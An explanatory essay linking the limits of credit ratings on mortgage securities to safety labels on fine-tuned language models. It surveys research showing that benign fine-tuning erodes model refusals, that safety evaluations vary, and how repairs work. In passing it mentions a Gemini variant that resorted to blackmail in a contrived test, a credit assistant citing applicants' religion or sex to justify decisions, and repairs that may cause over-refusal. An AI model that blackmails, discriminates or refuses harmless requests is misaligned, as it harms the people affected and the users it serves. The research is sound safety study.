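Hanson and Sunderam (2012) argue in *Are There Too Many Safe Securities?* that tranching leaves too few specialists able to judge loan pools when conditions worsen. An investor has to pay in advance for the loan databases, computer models and trained analysts needed to judge a pool. In good times lenders finance themselves mainly with safe debt. The ability to judge pools earns investors almost nothing on that debt, so few acquire it.

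The model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose 100 lenders each have a pool of loans worth financing, and building the capacity to analyse one pool costs 2. In good periods, which are nine in ten, informed investors earn 0.5 on each of the 100 pools. In bad periods, uninformed investors don't invest, and informed ones earn 10 on each pool they can finance. Investors will build capacity for 45 pools, because the cost of 90 then equals their expected earnings of 45 from good periods and 45 from bad ones. When a bad period arrives, the other 55 pools get no financing, even though they are sound.

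Now suppose a regulator limits safe debt, so that informed investors earn 0.7 per pool in good times. They will build capacity for 63 pools, 18 more than before. If each pool financed in a bad period creates a surplus of 30, the extra capacity is worth 54 on average and costs 36 to build. Lenders gain as a group, but none would limit its safe debt voluntarily, because each saves money by issuing it in good times and a lender that supported the analysts would have no guarantee of their help later. The argument assumes that analysts are slow to train and investors are slow to raise money, and both assumptions seem reasonable. It also implies that markets could freeze again even if everybody had learned to rate tranches correctly.

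### Bad loans that no buyer can find

If a seller hid bad loans well enough, more analysts would not help buyers find them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a way to hide them in full view of the buyers.

In their model, a seller owns loans in many classes, such as loans to people in New Jersey with credit scores in a certain range. Every loan in a few of the classes will fail, and only the seller knows which classes. Each remaining loan independently has an even chance of failing. The seller has to package all the loans into many securities and sell them.

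Suppose each security covers 400 loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of them fail. With no bad loans, about 200 fail on average, and more than 230 fail only about once in 900 times. If the seller includes 60 bad loans, the average rises to 230 and the security fails nearly half the time. The seller can do this to a chosen group of securities, leave the others slightly better than they should be, and charge the full price for all of them.

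The buyers know how many bad classes to expect and can see which loans are in which security. Rigging leaves a trace, because the chosen securities draw unusually often on the same few classes. But a buyer who does not know which classes are bad would have to search all the possible groups, and there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 classes out of 1,000. The paper shows that finding the trace amounts to the known computer science problem of spotting an unusually dense cluster of links in a large random network. If no fast method exists for solving that problem, no real buyer can tell the rigged portfolio from an honest one.

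The damage depends on the type of security. Suppose there are four times as many loan classes as securities, with 400 loans in each security, and ignore constant factors in the formulas. If the bad classes would cost a direct buyer of the loans 100, they cost buyers of the all-or-nothing securities about 20 when the seller packs honestly and about 200 when the seller rigs the packing. For ordinary senior tranches, which lose only the excess above the threshold, the figures are 1 and 10. Adding a second layer of all-or-nothing securities reduces the loss to almost nothing under honest packing and raises it to the largest possible under rigged packing.

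The result of Arora and colleagues depends on an unproved assumption, although it fits the best search methods they knew of. The result applies to very large portfolios in which the numbers of loans, classes and securities are related in particular ways. Arora and colleagues do not show that any bank rigged its CDOs. In some versions of their model, buyers could not prove the rigging even after the losses, so the theory is hard to test against history. They also describe securities that a seller could not rig in this way, at least in their simple setting.

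### Downgrades, haircuts and losses

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 per cent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgage and other consumer-loan securities, and 14 per cent of those that had started at AAA. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches in CDOs of this kind that year, and 27 of them fell to "junk", the grades below investment quality. An index of BBB mortgage securities from early 2007, the kind used to build these CDOs, dropped from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

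Lenders in the repo market responded as the theory of debt predicts, by asking for more collateral. Gorton and Metrick calculated the average haircut across nine kinds of collateral, excluding American government bonds. It rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in late 2008, and lenders stopped accepting some collateral altogether. They roughly estimated the size of the repo market at $10 trillion, in which case a rise in the average haircut from zero to 20 per cent would leave borrowers $2 trillion short. ICMA, a trade body for the bond markets, argues that the model behind this account has serious calibration flaws. The average also gives every kind of collateral equal weight, regardless of how much borrowers used it, so it is a poor guide to how much money lenders withdrew.

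Haircuts and downgrades reflected fear and expected losses. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked actual losses on mortgage securities without government backing to the end of 2013. Those initially rated AAA had lost 2.3 per cent on average, and the subprime securities among them did particularly well. The figure covers tranches of the original mortgage pools but not CDOs made by re-pooling tranches.

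A loss of 2.3 per cent is small for securities that many people remember as worthless, but it is too high for AAA, because Fitch's historical figures put the chance that an AAA corporate bond defaults at all within ten years at 0.19 per cent. An investor who held a typical first-pool AAA tranche to the end lost little, but one who needed to borrow against it in late 2008 might have raised only half its value or nothing. Such a borrower was in the same position as the solvent bank in Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom's model, which owns a good claim but cannot turn enough of it into cash.

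### Which conditions failed

AAA mortgage securities most clearly violated the condition that failures should not be strongly correlated. Falling house prices stopped borrowers across the country from refinancing, and pooling loans could not protect against that.

In the first pools, the buffer beneath the AAA tranches absorbed most of the losses. It failed in the second pools because it consisted of other middle tranches, which were likely to be wiped out in the same year as the ones they were supposed to protect.

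Buyers also knew less than lenders and CDO sellers did. Lenders did not pass on everything they knew about borrowers, and CDO sellers chose what went into the CDOs. This difference in knowledge mattered once buyers began to doubt the buffer.

Losses from defaults could all be measured on one scale, in money. The condition about handling also held for any particular bond, because buying it didn't change the mortgages inside. But if Rajan and colleagues are right, investors as a group affected the mortgages that lenders made next, so the record of older loans was a poor basis for trusting new ones.

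### Repairs since the crisis

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires American securitisers or lenders to keep 5 per cent of the risk in the mortgages they securitise, although regulators later exempted many standard home loans. The European Union has a 5 per cent rule too. Legislators hoped that sellers with money at stake would choose better loans.

Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, offer some support for this from about 500,000 loans securitised in 2001, 2002 and 2005. They compared pools by the size of the equity tranche, the bottom layer, which sellers usually kept at first. Pools with an above-average equity tranche had a delinquency rate 1.8 percentage points lower than their recorded features would predict, against an average rate of 28 per cent. The difference was concentrated in pools with many undocumented loans, where sellers had the most private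 knowledge. But these sellers had chosen how much to keep, so buyers could take a large stake as a sign that the seller trusted the loans. Buyers can't infer this when the law requires every seller to keep a stake, though sellers still have a reason to care about losses.

Regulators have also made sellers disclose more. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules in 2014 that require data on each loan behind publicly offered mortgage securities, and European law requires similar reports. An investor with analysts and models can use these data to check whether the loans are concentrated in one region or year, which summary figures might hide. The data would not expose the rigging that Arora and colleagues describe, because buyers in their model already see the contents of every security.

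The EU goes further and puts duties on the buyer that apply even to AAA-rated securities. Under its Securitisation Regulation, which has applied since 2019, pension funds, insurers, banks and other institutional investors must check before buying that the lender had sound credit standards, that the seller has kept its 5 per cent and that the required data are available. They must also assess the risks of the loans and the tranche structure themselves, and monitor them after buying.

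By design, the duty removes much of the saving that made these securities attractive. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed restoring some of it by no longer requiring investors to verify the compliance of sellers established and supervised in the EU. Investors would still have to assess the risks of what they bought.

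## Medical and legal models fine-tuned from safety-trained ones

Fine-tuning a model changes the weights that the upstream developer tested. The base model's model card therefore helps a deployer that fine-tunes only if the tested behaviour survives fine-tuning. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models to find out whether it does.

Some of the 100 models were medical and legal fine-tunes already in wide use. Others were controlled adaptations of openly released models, which the researchers tested alongside the originals. The first group reflects what people deploy, but the makers of those models may have changed many things at once. The controlled adaptations make it easier to attribute a change in behaviour to the fine-tuning.

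The researchers used both general and domain-specific safety tests. They found that fine-tuning that wasn't intended to weaken safety still changed measured safety by large amounts, and the changes differed between models. A single model frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others.

These contradictions make a label harder to rely on than a steady decline would. If fine-tuning always lowered a model's refusal rate by five points, a deployer could subtract five from the figure on the model card. No fixed deduction works when the score may rise or fall by an unknown amount depending on the test. Khan and colleagues conclude that a deployer has to re-evaluate the model after fine-tuning, in the setting where people will use it. They also warn that failures can appear outside the domain the model was fine-tuned for, where a company that sells medical software might not think to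 look.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

The problem became widely known in 2023 through *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Afterwards both models complied with more harmful requests, even though the data contained nothing harmful. The increase varied with the kind of harm and the training settings. Both models could still do ordinary tasks reasonably well, so a company that tested only those tasks could easily have missed the change. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same research, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), warned that no known countermeasure was guaranteed to prevent the problem.

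Specialist models soon showed the same weakness. The network equipment company Cisco, which also sells AI security products, tested biomedical, financial and legal variants of Llama-2-7B that Microsoft researchers had released. According to Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment*, the variants were more than 22 times as likely as the original to give harmful answers. This ratio depends partly on how rarely the original gave such answers, so it is a poor measure of how often the variants did.

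*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes training several open chat models, with up to eight billion weights, on 5,000 pairs of real messages from booking support. On average, the models strongly refused 42.6 per cent of harmful test requests before the training and less than 10 per cent afterwards. The drop was largest when the messages still contained customers' personal details, although it is unclear why those details would affect how a model responds to harmful requests.

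These results all show a decline in safety. Khan and colleagues' mixed results come from a larger and more varied set of models and several tests on each.

### The same training run, five times over

Part of the disagreement between safety scores is due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, set out to measure how much. They fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 questions with answers, and neither included any questions about safety.

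Each training run went through the data five times, and the researchers saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each pass. They did every run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples. With two models and two datasets, this produced 100 checkpoints. A further experiment, described below, brought the total to 150.

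They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should decline. It has ten requests in each of 44 categories, including insults, terrorism, and unqualified medical and legal advice. Another language model, trained on human judgements, classified each reply by whether it gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that received such help.

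Fine-tuning raised the score substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise was less predictable. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on four passes through Dolly could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. The seed probably did not cause all of that gap, because the models also chose their words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.7. A single model's score varied across five tests even without retraining, and fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals.

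If the clinic's supplier retrains its assistant every few months to reflect new treatment guidelines, each new model's safety depends partly on chance, even if the procedure stays the same. A test of January's version is weak evidence about April's, and a single test of either could by chance make it look safer than it is.

The harmfulness score also doesn't measure how bad a harmful answer is. Fraser and colleagues used a Google tool to estimate how likely readers are to find the models' replies to hate-speech requests toxic. Among the Mistral models trained on Dolly, both the average and the worst replies became more toxic. The Llama models fulfilled more requests after training, but the average toxicity of their replies changed much less. One Llama reply that counted as fulfilling a request was essentially harmless. Two models with the same harmfulness score could therefore present quite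 different risks.

The automated judge is another source of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with 12 versions of the instructions for marking six models' replies. The judge marked between 13.3 and 37.5 per cent of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the version. Most of this variation came from wording, not from asking for a different kind of assessment. Rewording the instructions while keeping their structure and framing moved a model's score by 10.8 points on average, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 versions.

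A deployer can avoid some of this confusion by testing the base model and its own fine-tune with the same questions, judge and instructions. The figure on the model card can replace its own test of the base model only if the card gives enough detail to repeat the test exactly.

### A model trained on its own answers

Fine-tuning could weaken refusals because of what the new examples contain, or because any further training disturbs the model. To separate these explanations, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had written, then fine-tuned that same model on them, again with five seeds for each dataset. These runs produced the other 50 checkpoints.

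Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. On the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass and ended only a little worse than it began. A model already gives high probability to text it wrote, so training on that text does not change the weights much. The experiment suggests that most of the damage comes from new content or a new format rather than from retraining itself.

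There is some doubt about which models the researchers started from. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but the names and links it gives for the Llama and Mistral models are for the versions without "Instruct" in their titles. In Meta's naming convention, which *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) also follows, Llama-3.2-1B is the base model and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is the instruction-tuned one.

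If Fraser and colleagues used the plain versions, their results need a different explanation. A plain model often responds to a harmful request by rambling or continuing the text, which counts as giving no help. Training it on Dolly would teach it to answer questions, including harmful ones, so its score would rise without any loss of safety training. The experiment with the model's own answers would also fit this explanation, because a model cannot learn to answer questions properly from its own poor attempts. The variation between seeds would remain a useful finding in either case. The evidence that harmless data can erode refusals would also remain useful, since Qi and colleagues and the booking-support study used chat models.

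### Medical models that became safer

The evidence on medical models is mixed, sometimes even for models with the same name. In 2026, two research groups compared models from *UltraMedical*, a family of medical fine-tunes, with general models.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) covers high-risk medical requests in ten categories. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6 per cent of the requests, and its UltraMedical fine-tune to 61.2 per cent. On a stricter measure, which focuses on harmful answers someone could act on, the rate rose from 1.5 to 47.5 per cent. Another medical fine-tune of the same Llama model reached only 4.8 per cent on the first measure. Fine-tuning the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its rate from 20.7 to 26.9 per cent. Different seeds or judges might well erase the two smaller increases, but could hardly explain the rise of almost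 60 points.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports the opposite result for UltraMedical. In its tests of language models as controllers for a robot that attends to patients, the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts. Three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs, and the result for Google's MedGemma depended on model size.

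Across all the pairs, the study found no significant safety benefit from medical training. Medical training may still affect safety, because improvements in some model families and losses in others can cancel out in an average. A hospital that buys a robot controller gets one model from one family, whose safety may differ from the average.

The two UltraMedical results can both be correct. Responding to a dangerous question in text and responding to a dangerous robot command are different tasks, and training could improve one and damage the other. The studies also used different tests and judges, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models. The study of medical requests is the closer match for the clinic's chat assistant, while a company building a care robot would have more reason to trust the robot study.

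Specialist models are also hard to rank by safety. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under a range of tests and scoring methods. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks, but the three whose ranks varied most were all fine-tuned for a particular domain. Meditron3 moved across six positions and WiroAI-Finance, a finance model, across nine. A buyer choosing between two mid-ranked medical models could reverse their order by picking another test.

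A deployer also cannot infer safety from how well the model does its job. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that changes in safety did not track general capability. The researchers translated harmless training data into nine languages and fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. In some settings the models complied with four times as many harmful requests as before, and the result depended on both the training language and the test language.

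### Why harmless training moves refusals

The same weights that produce a model's refusals also produce its medical advice and booking confirmations. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the example answers more probable. In a typical set of examples, the answers give people what they ask for, so the training repeatedly rewards helpful answers. If the data contain no harmful requests, the training doesn't penalise the model for starting to answer those too.

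Two studies from 2026 examined what fine-tuning changes inside models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. *DataShield* (2026) compares the activations at the last word or word fragment of each harmful request before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers scored the activations along two directions, one associated with harmful requests and one with compliance, and both scores tended to rise. Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separable in the activations, so the researchers attribute the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply rather than a failure to recognise harm.

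*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar account and locates the change mainly in the late layers. There, fine-tuning disrupts the link between the model's internal representation of harm and its decision to refuse, but the representation itself survives. If this is right, a model that can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones when asked may still answer the dangerous ones, so deployers should not be reassured by that ability.

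The second study also found that some examples in a harmless dataset can cause the collapse by pushing the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety, but that the collapse also happens without such conflicts. The common idea that a few examples cause most of the damage, and that a deployer could protect the model by leaving them out, therefore doesn't always hold.

### Drift towards the safety-relevant weights

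Engineers have tried to protect refusals during fine-tuning by identifying the directions in the weights that affect safety and keeping updates away from them. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. This approach looks promising because refusals seem to depend on relatively few directions. If a model has n weights and safety depends on d directions, a random change will on average have only d/n of its squared length in those directions. With 8,000 such directions and eight billion weights, that fraction is one in a million.

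In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this protection does not last. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, and that direction changes as the weights move. A path that begins by avoiding the sensitive directions can therefore curve into them.

An invented example with two weights shows how. Let x be a weight that matters for the medical task and y one that refusals depend on, with both starting at zero. Suppose the training error is

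error = −x − cxy

where c is a small positive number. At the start, a change in y makes no difference to the error because x is zero, so training increases only x. Once x is above zero, however, increasing y also lowers the error, and training begins to move it. After a training time t, x is roughly t and y is roughly ct²/2.

Suppose the loss on refusals is ½λy², where λ measures how sensitive refusals are to y. Substituting for y gives λc²t⁴/8. The figures below use c = 0.02 and λ = 100.

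| Training time | Movement in x | Movement in y | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. An engineer who examined only the first step would see no movement in y, and one who stopped checking at time 1 would have little idea how large the loss would become.

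Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that safety is concentrated in a few directions where small movements do great damage, that the first updates barely move the model in those directions, and that the curvature of the training error bends the path towards them. They call this last effect curvature coupling, and the constant c in the example is its strength. Under these conditions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

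In the example, an engineer could solve the problem by holding y fixed, but only because y remains the weight that matters. In a real model, the sensitive directions can change as the other weights move, so a list of them made before training can go out of date. Springer and colleagues criticise existing defences for treating the list as permanent and call for methods that take curvature into account.

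Their mathematics is a limited guide to real fine-tunes. The main proof assumes that the base model is already as good as it can be at every safety skill, so any movement in a sensitive direction makes it worse. The proof therefore can't account for a medical model that becomes safer than its base. The fourth-power growth also applies only early in fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first pass through the data, while Qi and colleagues had seen a small fall between one pass and five.

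*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) disputes the assumption that safety occupies a few directions of its own. Its experiments on five models from the Llama and Qwen families found no such separation, and it argues that safety is thoroughly entangled with what the model has learned in general. The two papers disagree about the geometry, but under either account it is hard for a deployer to preserve the refusals while training everything else.

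### Whether better data would prevent the loss

Springer and colleagues' formula implies that better training data could reduce the loss, although they argue that choosing better data cannot fix the problem. The loss is proportional to the square of the coupling, c, which depends on the fine-tuning task, so data that halved c would cut the loss to a quarter.

Some practical evidence suggests that careful choice of training data helps preserve safety. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traced losses of safety to particular training examples and used the results to build an improved dataset. Models trained on it resisted attacks better and scored about as well on capability tests. Having another language model choose which examples to remove gave much smaller gains, if any, which suggests that the examples responsible do not look dangerous.

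*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes an attempt at Google DeepMind to remove unwanted traits from a version of Gemini by filtering its training examples, whose answers another model had written. Two of the traits were confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting the questions altogether did not. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the traits, even though they had access to a leading laboratory's whole training process. A firm that writes software for clinics has far less to work with, and checking its treatment guidelines for harmful content would probably tell it very little about how fine-tuning on them would change the model.

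The UltraMedical robot results and the improved dataset are evidence that fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. But a deployer cannot tell from the safety label, or from its own data, whether its model has become less safe.

### An altered asset with no junior layer

Fine-tuning fails the condition that the holder's handling must not change what backs the claim. The upstream developer's test results may be accurate, but they describe weights that the deployer no longer uses. A pawnbroker who rebuilt a watch could not rely on an earlier valuation for the same reason.

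The model also lacks the buffer that junior tranches provide in a pool of mortgages, because nothing ranks its behaviours by which should absorb losses first. The clinic's supplier cannot arrange for fine-tuning to weaken the model's caution about rude jokes before its caution about children's doses. Qi and colleagues found that the losses were uneven across kinds of harm, and nobody had chosen which kinds would be worst affected.

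The medical results give little support for the idea that a very good starting score protects against later failures. The Llama model started with far fewer unsafe responses than the Qwen model, but its UltraMedical version ended up with far more. A filter or a clerk outside the model could catch some failures, but the deployer has to provide it, and the base model's refusal rate does not measure how well it works.

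The opposite verdicts on UltraMedical also make it hard to measure the losses on one scale. Better behaviour as a robot controller does not make up for the harm to a patient who acts on a dangerous answer from a chatbot. The upstream developer and the deployer may be equally ignorant about a new fine-tune, but any user who wants to misuse it can find its weaknesses by trying requests.

If fine-tunes of the same base model fail in different ways, their failures are less correlated than mortgage defaults in a housing slump, and an insurer covering hundreds of them could spread the risk. The clinic's supplier has only one assistant, so it can't spread its risk this way.

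The supplier can use the theory of debt to work out when to test. Suppose that releasing the assistant earns 100 if it behaves safely and loses 400 if it does not, and that a perfect test costs 10. If the base model has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, testing it avoids an average loss of 4, which is less than the test costs. If fine-tuning raises the chance to 15 per cent, the same test avoids an average loss of 60. Real tests disagree with one another, so they are far from perfect, but one that caught only half of the unsafe models and never rejected a safe one would still avoid an average loss of 30, three times its cost.

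## A lender's fine-tuned credit assistant

A model's general safety score can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse at the task its deployer cares about. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe an example from lending in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to make an assistant for assessing credit risk, then compared it with the original model.

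The assistant's refusal rate on a general test of harmful requests fell from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent, and a score for the quality of its lending decisions rose from 0.341 to 0.524. A lender that saw only these results would probably release the assistant.

The researchers also tried prompts meant to provoke unfair lending decisions. The starting model refused 8.3 per cent of them, and the fine-tuned model refused none. The share of answers that used a protected trait, such as the applicant's sex or religion, to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent.

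A general test is unlikely to detect this, because a request for help with a weapon has little in common with a loan application that mentions the applicant's religion. Domyn (2026), an AI company that built its own financial safety test, argues that the danger in finance comes from requests that sound professionally plausible, and that most existing tests focus on general harms. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the credit assistant's results support it.

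The starting model's results matter even more to anyone relying on a label. The model cited protected traits in two-thirds of its answers before it had been trained on any loan data. A model card could have accurately listed its general refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, but that rate does not measure fair lending. Every lender that built on the model would have started with the same weakness, including one that used the model without further training. Their products could therefore fail in similar ways even if each lender used different training data.

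### What 24 prompts can show

Seth and colleagues do not state how many fair-lending prompts they used, but 24 is the smallest number that fits all their percentages. If that is right, refusals fell from two to none and answers citing a trait rose from 16 to 23. The general results fit a test of 200 prompts, with refusals falling from 183 to 175. Pooling the two tests would give a refusal rate of 82.6 per cent before fine-tuning and 78.1 per cent afterwards, which would not show the rise in answers citing a trait.

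The usual error bar, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), works badly with so few prompts. For no refusals out of 24, it gives an error of zero, as if another 24 prompts were certain to produce no refusals either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small tests. The ranges below use one of them, the exact binomial interval.

| Result on the fair-lending prompts | Count | 95 per cent range for the true rate |
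|---|---|---|
| Starting model refused | 2 of 24 | 1% to 27% |
| Fine-tuned model refused | 0 of 24 | 0% to 14% |
| Starting model cited a trait | 16 of 24 | 45% to 84% |
| Fine-tuned model cited a trait | 23 of 24 | 79% to nearly 100% |

The drop from two refusals to none is very weak evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. Two refusals placed at random among the 48 answers would both be the starting model's about one time in four.

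The evidence on protected traits is stronger. Only one answer from the fine-tuned model cited no trait. If both models received the same prompts, either seven answers began citing a trait and none stopped, or eight began and one stopped. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 1.6 per cent of the time in the first case and 3.9 per cent in the second. Fine-tuning therefore probably made the model cite traits more often, though the test does not measure by how much. These calculations treat the prompts as independent, and prompts on one subject may not be. Training again with a different random seed could also give a different result.

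The clearest finding is that the starting model already cited protected traits often, in 45 per cent of its answers to such prompts even at the favourable end of the range. A small test can reveal a failure this common but cannot show that a model is safe. A model that passed all 24 prompts might still fail on up to 14 per cent of similar ones, and a tester would need about 370 passes in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent. Because the prompts were adversarial, none of these figures estimates how often the assistant would cite somebody's religion in ordinary loan work.

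### A defect that depends on the law

The lender's legal duties partly determine whether an answer is a serious defect. Since 1976, America's Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited lenders from discriminating on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules, removed the "effects test" in April 2026. Under that test, a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) still prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of a protected trait.

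According to the law firm Venable's summary, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on 21 July and the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If an assistant writes that an applicant's religion is a reason to turn down the loan, an investigator might treat that record as such evidence, although the lender could argue that it never intended the result.

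Lenders still have reasons to test for unequal effects. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that lenders can still be liable for them under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The federal rule could also change again. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts development organisations challenged it in court on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. A test that counts explicit references to traits would miss a model that turned down more applicants from one group without mentioning the trait. An upstream developer that publishes one model card for users everywhere can hardly promise that a model meets all these standards.

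Regulators already expect lenders to check the conventional statistical models they buy. Regulation B sets conditions that a credit-scoring system must meet to count as statistically sound. A lender may use a system built on several lenders' pooled data, but it must validate the system on its own data once it has some.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, likewise describes validating vendors' models and evaluating any customisation as sound practice. The guidance creates no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. A bank therefore gets detailed advice on checking a conventional scoring model it buys, but only a reminder to choose suitable controls through its general risk management if it fine-tunes a language model for similar work.

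### Sixteen fine-tunes with the same settings

To see how much the damage depends on the model and the data, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four open chat models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for 16 combinations in all. Each run used the same settings and made one pass through the data. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so it takes little compute. They averaged the refusal rates on seven general safety tests.

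| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

The last five columns show the change in percentage points. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less than before, and the other did not change. Training on code made almost no difference to Qwen but cut the smaller Llama's refusal rate from 78.1 to 13.6 per cent. As with the medical models, a high starting score did not prevent a drop, and here the subject of the training data was also a poor predictor of the change.

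The direction of change is more consistent here than in the 100 models that Khan and colleagues examined. The identical training settings may explain some of that, and averaging seven tests can hide an improvement on one of them. Averaging can also hide large differences between tests. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5 per cent of requests on the HarmBench test and 22.1 per cent on AdvBench. The scoring may explain some of this gap, because AdvBench replies count as refusals only if they open with a standard refusal phrase, while HarmBench uses another language model to judge them.

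The credit assistant fell four points on its own general test, about the same as the changes from maths training, which were the smallest in the table. A deployer who used general refusals to decide which models to inspect closely would have put the assistant near the bottom of the list.

### What the repairs restored

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its refusal rate on HarmBench, a general safety test, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. It began answering requests such as how to make illegal drugs. The medical exam score alone would not have revealed this damage.

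One repair, called task arithmetic, starts with a copy of the model that has had extra safety training. The engineer subtracts the original model's weights from those of the copy, and adds a fraction of the difference to the fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − original weights)

With α set to 0.2, the repair took about three seconds and raised refusals to 72.0 per cent, while the exam score was 50.0 per cent. At full strength, it cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and the exam score to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a four-option exam.

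A more selective method, SafeMerge, adjusts the weights layer by layer. It also raised HarmBench refusals to 72.0 per cent, about halfway back to the original rate, and the exam score rose to 53.1 per cent. A third method, RESTA, raised refusals on HarmBench but lowered them on AdvBench from 81.5 to 76.5 per cent. Deployers therefore need to test the repaired model too, on more than one measure.

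The researchers repaired the credit assistant by first changing its weights and then adding steering, which adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes but leaves the weights unchanged. The fair-lending counts below assume 24 prompts.

| Measure | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After weight repair | After repair and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests refused | 91.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
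| Fair-lending prompts refused | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Answers citing a trait | 16 | 23 | 22 | 20 |
| Quality of lending decisions | 0.341 | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.622 |

The repaired assistant refused more general harmful requests than the starting model, but it still cited protected traits more often. The repair reduced the number of answers citing them from 23 to 20, a difference small enough to be chance. A lender that checked the repair with the general test would conclude that the assistant was safer than the starting model.

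The diagnosis traced the damage mainly to the model's later layers, but strong steering there made the assistant much worse at its work. The results in the table came from gentler steering in the early layers. The researchers also added a filter to screen the assistant's answers, which could act as a buffer, but they did not measure its effect separately.

Some repairs in the 16-model experiment raised refusals well above their original level. One method, which trains the finished model to unlearn harmful behaviour, raised the refusal rate of the smaller Llama trained on code from 13.6 to 99.1 per cent. A rate that high might mean the model also refuses harmless requests. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher average as a certificate of safety. Another repair reduced a model's maths score to zero.

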